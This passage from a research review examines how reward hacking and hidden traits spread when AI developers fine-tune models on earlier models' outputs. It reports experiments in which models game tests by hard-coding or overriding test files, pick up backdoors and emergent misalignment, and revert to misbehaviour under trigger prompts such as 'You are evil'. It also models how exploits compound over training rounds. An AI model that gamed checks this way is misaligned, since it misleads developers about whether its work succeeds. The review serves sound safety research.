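| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
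| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The large effects appear only where the training and test prompts match. The other figures hardly change with the LoRA rank, so they probably reflect how often the model names wolves under each test prompt anyway. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel. The prompt result is less reassuring for a developer who recycles outputs, because companies tend to fine-tune with the same conversation markers that their products use.

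Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so these results may or may not depend on LoRA. The preferences that Nief and colleagues tested, for animals, trees and bands, are also mild, whereas *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites research in which students also picked up capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). An RL run changes a model much more than a sentence about wolves does, and developers recycle millions of words of the model's reasoning on the tasks where it learned to cheat.

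A teacher may be able to pass on a trait without writing the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects the examples in existing preference data that agree most with a prompted teacher. If such selection is enough, a hacking model that only scores or ranks another model's answers could also influence a successor.

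Fine-tuning a different base model would weaken the hidden route, but the developer would have to give up its own best starting point. It would not stop the student from learning from visible reasoning about tests, which raised hacking in GPT-4o even though GPT-4o-mini had written the data. An easier precaution would be to examine the student after fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify hidden traits without access to the training data, by comparing the LoRA update with directions for particular words in the base model.

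### What else changes in a model that learns to hack

If learning to hack made a model misbehave in other ways, filtering out the hacks would leave the other misbehaviour in the data. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in the company's production RL environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

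The UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss on programming problems with three loopholes. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them. In others, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes.

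Most models learned to hack, but the misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs with documents and no hints, both Olmo models learned to hack and gave misaligned responses in 5.7 to 12.8 percent of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of these responses came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent in the worst run. The increase in the smaller Olmo model was not clearly significant, because a control model trained without the loopholes had also become more misaligned. In runs that combined the documents with the hints, gpt-oss-120b became less misaligned.

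In a second open attempt, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b with RL on a wider range of hackable programming tasks, without documents or hints. Both models came to hack often and tried hacks in new environments, but their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero. The researchers suspect that the models learned a set of techniques rather than a general disposition.

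Both models did become broadly misaligned when the same researchers trained them with SFT on examples of insecure code. Recycled outputs also shape later models through SFT, so RL results may understate the risk from a hacking model's unfiltered outputs. The open replications are more reassuring about filtered outputs, since they suggest that a hacking model's answers without exploits may be mostly ordinary.

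General tests could also miss some of the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples. A developer checking a model trained on recycled coding transcripts should therefore include questions that look like coding tasks.

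### Changing the prompt instead of the answers

The GPT-4o-mini experiment showed that the prompt attached to an answer can determine what a model learns from it. Inoculation prompting, which Khalifa and colleagues tried during RL, uses this effect deliberately. In SFT, developers can keep the bad examples and add an instruction to their prompts that asks for the bad behavior.

This could help because SFT pushes up the score of each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives the first token of a hack a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, but an instruction to hack that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the push to 0.1. Much of what the model still learns is tied to the instruction.

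In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python solutions that were all hard-coded to pass a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test and failed otherwise, the trained model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, although none of the training solutions were correct. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse.

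Adding the instruction to clean data did not significantly harm task performance, so developers would not have to know which examples contain hacks. But they would have to know what kind of behaviour to ask for. The wording can also matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The method also made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

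Recontextualisation, more generally, means generating an answer under one prompt and training on it under another. Wichers and colleagues outline a version for RL but leave testing it to later research. In their version, the model answers an ordinary prompt and then trains on that answer as if the prompt had asked for the unwanted behaviour. The direction of the change matters, because the GPT-4o-mini experiment went the other way, from a prompt that encouraged hacking to a neutral one, and increased hacking.

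When training on filtered outputs from a hacking checkpoint, the natural choice would be a prompt that explains the reasoning left in the data, such as one stressing that automated tests will decide the score. Keeping such a prompt during training reduced hacking in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. But a checkpoint that learned to hack through RL wrote its answers under ordinary prompts, so developers would have to write a suitable prompt themselves, and nobody has reported trying this.

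The main drawback of inoculation, as in Countdown-Code, is that the model can still produce the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt, but "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

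Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt with the opposite meaning to the training instruction can also trigger the trained behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time under the training instruction, and often under "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

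Two 2026 papers propose ways to reduce this leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* adds the instruction to only part of the data. In all 36 comparisons, the unwanted trait appeared less under unrelated or similar prompts than with standard inoculation, though three of the differences could be due to chance. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that its alternative to the instruction also leaked much less. A variant that preserved more of the wanted skills leaked more than the first version, but still less than the instruction.

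Leakage also depends on who wrote the data. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set with the instruction that had produced the answers. When given that instruction with other questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. In tests of two other models on a wider range of data, conditional misalignment was higher the less probable the training text was under the model. Including the reasoning behind the text reduced this misalignment but did not eliminate it. An RL checkpoint's transcripts are probably less surprising to a sibling model than transcripts from another company's model, but more surprising than the sibling's own, so inoculating recycled data would probably leave some leakage.

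## How fast contamination compounds over rounds

Exploits that survive one round of RL, selection and fine-tuning can carry over into the next. They accumulate faster when training amplifies them more, selection favours them more and filters remove fewer of them.

### A formula for several rounds

The formula for rejection sampling gives the odds of exploit to honest answer after one round of selection. Extending it to a full cycle takes two more factors. The training gain is the odds of an exploit in the trained model's answers divided by the odds in its fine-tuning data, and it covers both SFT and any RL that follows. The other factor is the effect of a filter on the odds. Together they give:

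odds in the next round's data = odds in this round's data × training gain × selection factor × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

This model is an illustration, not a measured law. It assumes the factors stay the same from round to round, which several experiments contradict.

Suppose the training gain is 1, so the model's cheating rate equals the share of cheating examples in its training data, and the selection factor is 2. Starting from the 1.2 percent in Countdown-Code, that share changes over the rounds as follows.

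| Round | No filter | 80% recall, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.49% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.01% |

Without a filter, the odds that an example is an exploit double every round. With one, they fall each round to about 0.4 of their previous value, because 2 × 0.2 / 0.99 is about 0.40. In a dataset of 600,000 examples that starts with 7,200 exploits, five rounds would raise that number to about 168,000 without a filter and reduce it to below 80 with one.

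Contamination stays constant when the three factors multiply to 1. Ignoring false positives, this happens at

break-even recall = 1 − 1 / (training gain × selection factor)

A filter with recall below the threshold slows the growth but doesn't stop it. False positives raise the threshold slightly, from 50 to 50.5 percent in the example above, because deleting clean examples makes the remaining exploits a larger share of the data.

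| Training gain × selection factor | Break-even recall | Rounds to go from 1.2% to over 50%, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 91 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 10 | 90% | 2 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 |

A slight selection advantage compounds slowly. If answers with a quirk pass 5 percent more often than others and nothing else favours the quirk, it needs 91 rounds to reach half of the data. Habits that spread within a few releases, as OpenAI's creature metaphors did, must have had a larger advantage, most likely from RL. A filter with 73 percent recall, about what the best model achieved at picking out hacking commands in long transcripts, can offset a combined growth factor of at most about 3.7 per round.

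### How the training recipe changes the result

If exploits always pass, a selection factor of 2 means that honest attempts pass half the time. If the model improves between rounds, its honest attempts will pass more often and the factor will fall. For example, if the honest pass rate rises from 50 to 90 percent over the five rounds, in steps of 10 points, the final share is about 7 percent instead of 28. But developers often respond to a better model by giving it harder problems, as the GLM-4.5 team did, and this pushes the factor back up.

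Restarting from a clean base model removes cheating that fine-tuning can leave in the weights. Suppose a model cheats in half of its answers and a perfect filter removes every exploit from its fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning moves the model four-fifths of the way towards the data, it still cheats in 10 percent of its answers when the next RL run begins, whereas a model restarted from a clean base would begin near zero. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical-world agents, describes such a restart between two stages of RL. The developers sample answers from the first-stage model and retrain the clean pre-training checkpoint on them. These answers must pass the same reward that the first-stage model trained against, so the selection favours cheating in the new data.

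Some evidence suggests that a habit fades when each generation starts fresh and nothing selects for the habit. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. They then trained a chain of ten models, each starting as a fresh copy of the base and learning only from number sequences written by the previous model. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. After the first generation, the odds of mentioning owls fell by about 16 percent per generation. By the formula, a selection factor of only 1.2 would have canceled this decline.

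That figure is a rough guide, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains for the teachers' high pass rate on the format filter. Demonstrations of an exploit would also teach it much more directly than number sequences teach a love of owls. Checking only a model's output can miss contamination. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their internal activations still showed the trait. They also describe research by Roe and colleagues, who restarted from the base model every round and tracked seven traits. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

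Mixing old, clean data into every round slows the spread of exploits and can stop it. Let m be the fraction of each round's data that comes from a fixed, clean set, and let G be the training gain times the selection factor. Exploits die out if (1 − m) × G is less than 1. Otherwise their share settles at ((1 − m)G − 1) / (G − 1). With G = 2 and a fifth of the data clean, the share reaches about 11 percent after five rounds and eventually settles at 60 percent. With half the data clean, it falls very slowly, to 1.1 percent after five rounds.

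This works only if the old data is clean. If the fixed half is the original data, which contains 1.2 percent exploits, the share of exploits rises to 3.9 percent after five rounds and levels off at about 8 percent.

Repairing the check so that exploits pass exactly as often as honest attempts stops contamination from growing but doesn't reduce it. If developers did this after the fifth unfiltered round, the share of exploits would stay at 28 percent. Bringing it back to about 1 percent would take four more rounds with the old check and the 80 percent filter. A new check that rejects exploits outright would reduce the share much faster, which is a good reason to rescore old transcripts when a check changes.

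### How much training gain varies

Countdown-Code reports the largest measured increase in hacking. After one cycle of SFT on data with 1.2 percent hacks, followed by RL, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3 percent of its answers, about a 2,100-fold increase in the odds. Other results from Khalifa and colleagues imply very different increases.

| Model | Hacks in SFT data | Hacking after RL | Implied training gain |
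|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, most probable token | 1.2% | 96.3% | about 2,100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random sampling | 1.2% | 85.0% | about 470 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | about 80% | about 76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | about 80% | about 16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | about 19% | about 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | near zero | probably below 1 |

Random sampling is the relevant setting for developers who recycle outputs, because rejection sampling needs varied answers. Even so, if contamination grew 470-fold each round, a filter would have to catch 99.8 percent of hacked outputs to keep it from growing.

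The formula fails for the two middle Llama-3.2-3B rows, where four times as much contamination led to the same final rate, so the gain was smaller with dirtier data. RL seems to have pushed the model towards a level of hacking that depended little on the starting share. If so, filtering out most of the hacks might only delay the problem, and the formula would overstate the benefit of a good but imperfect filter. The formula also predicts no hacking when the starting data is clean, but Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack 60 percent of the time through RL alone.

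A model's outputs after RL can contain a much larger share of cheats than Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang and colleagues found that after ordinary RL on their hackable programming problems, 82 to 91 percent of the attempts that passed the visible tests were cheats. Rejection sampling with the same tests would keep all of these passing attempts, including the cheats. A filter would have to catch 99.7 to 99.9 percent of the cheats to bring their share down to Countdown-Code's 1.2 percent. When Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating during RL with their most effective monitor, cheats made up only 1.5 percent of passing attempts, and honest passes rose from 5 to 8 percent of all attempts to about 31 percent. Preventing the hacks therefore looks much easier than removing them afterwards, at least when a monitor for them already exists.

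Training gain can also be less than 1. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a particular way, then trained them further on their own answers to new prompts. With one answer per prompt and no selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, while sycophancy, measured as agreeing with a user's wrong sum, hardly changed. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the model instead kept the answer it was most confident in.

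The paper proves that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes a habit more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. In most of its experiments, the rate of misbehaviour varied by less than 10 points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers, so selection could do little to change how common it was. The paper attributes the difference between sycophancy and reward hacking to the form of the answers, because sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise, while the hacks varied a great deal and were probably harder to copy.

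An exploit that RL has reduced to one routine, such as always overriding the test file in the same way, would be closer to the template. Africa and Mani also tested only one round, on models that had recently learned to hack from examples, and further training on almost anything might weaken such a new habit. But hacking increased in their exploratory runs on 70-billion-parameter models.

### Fifteen rounds on GPT-3.5

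Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues ran the clearest early experiment with many rounds in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model answered 400 multiple-choice prompts five times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

The researchers had designed all the tasks so that a bad answer scored highest. In one, the user stated a false belief and agreeing with it earned a higher score. In another, the prompt showed how many points the grader would give each option, and a wrong option got the most. The researchers then measured hacking on four tasks not used in training, such as choosing between a correct program and a list of special cases that passes a faulty test. Hacking on these tasks rose 2.6-fold on average. The increase ranged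 from 1 percentage point on a task about sorting emails to 19 points on the choice of programs.

A 2.6-fold rise over 15 rounds is compound growth of under 7 percent per round. That is slow compared with Countdown-Code, but it measures only transfer, because the held-out tasks were never used for selection. After training, the model also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer. This resembles the reasoning about tests that raised hacking in the later GPT-4o-mini experiment, and it is one way a habit could spread from tasks where selection favours it to tasks where it doesn't.

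The training was extreme, since cheating was the best-scoring choice on every prompt in this run, and the researchers describe the tasks as overly simplistic. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models. Later research has mostly changed the source of the hacks instead of adding rounds. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and the first o1 models gamed their tasks after reflecting repeatedly on their own attempts within a single context, without training on a series of such tasks. It also used this process to produce the high-scoring outputs for expert iteration, so the selection step can pick up exploits that ordinary sampling might rarely find. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, from 2025, found that models fine-tuned on demonstrations of harmless hacks also hacked in new ways and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly. Neither paper measures contamination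 in recycled data round by round.

### The theory of models trained on their own selected outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied this kind of loop mathematically, with image generators in mind. In each round, a model draws K samples, and a user keeps one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The next model learns the distribution of the kept samples exactly. When K is large, the probability of a sample x changes as follows:

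p_next(x) = p(x) × e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r over the model's samples)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of one sample relative to another by e raised to the difference in their rewards. This is the multi-round formula with a training gain of 1 and no filter, and a selection factor of 2 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds are equivalent to RL from human preferences with a penalty, proportional to 1/t, for moving away from the starting model. The average reward keeps rising, the variance of the reward shrinks to zero, and the model converges on the highest-reward samples that the starting model could produce.

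In one experiment, they retrained an image generator ten times, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any label at all, the mix of classes became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The second case is close to how a quirk spreads, because the reward correlated with particular classes even though nobody was selecting for them.

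When applied directly to exploits, however, the theory predicts much less growth than the five-round example. As in the simplified model of RL, an exploit and a correct answer earn the same reward, so selection never changes the ratio between them. It only removes failures, and the exploit share stops growing once they are gone. Under a strict pass-or-fail check, an exploit share of 1.2 percent with an honest pass rate of 50 percent would rise to 2.4 percent after the first round and stay there. The five-round example assumes that honest attempts keep failing half the time.

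Four of the theory's assumptions fail in ways that affect this prediction:

- **The model learns the selected distribution exactly.** A language model generalises to new problems instead, and an exploit such as overriding the test file usually carries over better than a solution. Honest attempts therefore keep failing on new problems, and the selection factor stays above 1.
- **Nothing new appears.** The loop can only reweight what the first model already produced. RL between rounds finds further exploits, so contamination can enter at any stage.
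- **The samples are unlimited.** In a real dataset, a rare exploit can vanish by chance. If it occurs once in a million answers, a set of 600,000 has about a 55 percent chance of containing none.
- **The reward is fixed.** Developers patch their checks and replace their judges. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that shift as the model does, and lists preference drift and loss of diversity as the main risks. A reward model that developers retrain on the current model's outputs could drift in the same way.

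The first two failures make contamination worse than the theory predicts. The third reduces it for very rare exploits, and the fourth can increase or reduce it.

The theory also covers mixing in data from a fixed reference source. Choosing one of K samples can make an answer at most K times as common in a round, so the model stays near the reference as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. With four samples per choice and 10 percent selected outputs, no answer can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference. Dev2's outputs made up about three-quarters of DeepSeek's large fine-tuning set, well outside the range where this guarantee applies. Even inside that range, the guarantee does not address exploits already in the reference data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested what happens when someone deliberately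 manipulates the selection, and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

### What anyone has measured over several rounds

No developer appears to have published the share of exploits in its fine-tuning data over three or more rounds of a real training pipeline. OpenAI's counts of creature words span several releases, but they measure growth in ChatGPT's answers, not shares of the training data. Published recipes tend to have few rounds. DeepSeek-R1 had two selection steps, counting the cold start, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* had one between its two RL stages. For pipelines this short, the size of the first increase in contamination matters more than its long-run growth.

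The closest published measurements over several rounds track wrong labels instead of hacks. *AERO* (2026) compares ways for a model to produce its own training labels without outside answer keys. When the label was the most common of several answers, its accuracy over five rounds was 70.0, 62.3, 44.5, 43.3 and 35.1 percent. The odds of a wrong label grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round on average, but the factor was 2.1 between the second and third rounds and only 1.05 between the third and fourth. With a method that corrected some of the labels, accuracy fell more slowly, from 72.3 to 50.9 percent. Unlike with exploits, the model has no particular reason to prefer wrong labels, though it will tend to repeat a mistake it has learned.

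Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied a cleaner case. They trained small models on problems slightly too hard for them, using labels made by joining the models' own answers to easier pieces. To add 1160 and 2245, for example, the method adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then writes the results side by side. This gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the carry from 60 + 45 is never added to 33. The method makes the same mistake whenever a carry crosses the join, much as a faulty test accepts the same exploit every time. Without a filter, the model improved at first and then got worse. When a filter rejected every sum with such a carry, the model kept improving and could still solve test sums that had one. In a more realistic task, the model wrote chains of Bash commands. Labels joined from its commands for single steps were more accurate than labels it wrote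 for the whole chain, but errors in the single commands limited further gains.

Differences between starting models also grew over rounds. In a task that involved finding routes through connected rooms, one starting model solved 99.4 percent of single rooms and another solved 79.9 percent. After twelve rounds of training on their own joined routes, the first solved 80.9 percent of larger mazes and the second solved 19.4 percent.

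Filtering left a gap in the training data that more rounds did not fill. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the joined labels could never contain a run longer than the longest in either half. Removing the wrong labels left no examples of longer runs, and accuracy on runs three symbols longer was close to zero with or without the filter. A filter for hacks could leave a similar gap if it deleted every example of some type of hard problem in every round.

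Errors don't always accumulate. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model's self-generated labels rose over three rounds, even as the selected problems got harder. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own harness, the program that directs how a model plans and uses tools. On 38 held-out programming tasks, the original agent hacked 55 percent of the time, and two later agents hacked 39 and then 32 percent of the time, although the selection process never measured hacking. The result shows that repeated selection on a score can reduce hacking, but it is weak evidence about recycled data because the agents changed their harness and were not retrained on their predecessors' transcripts.
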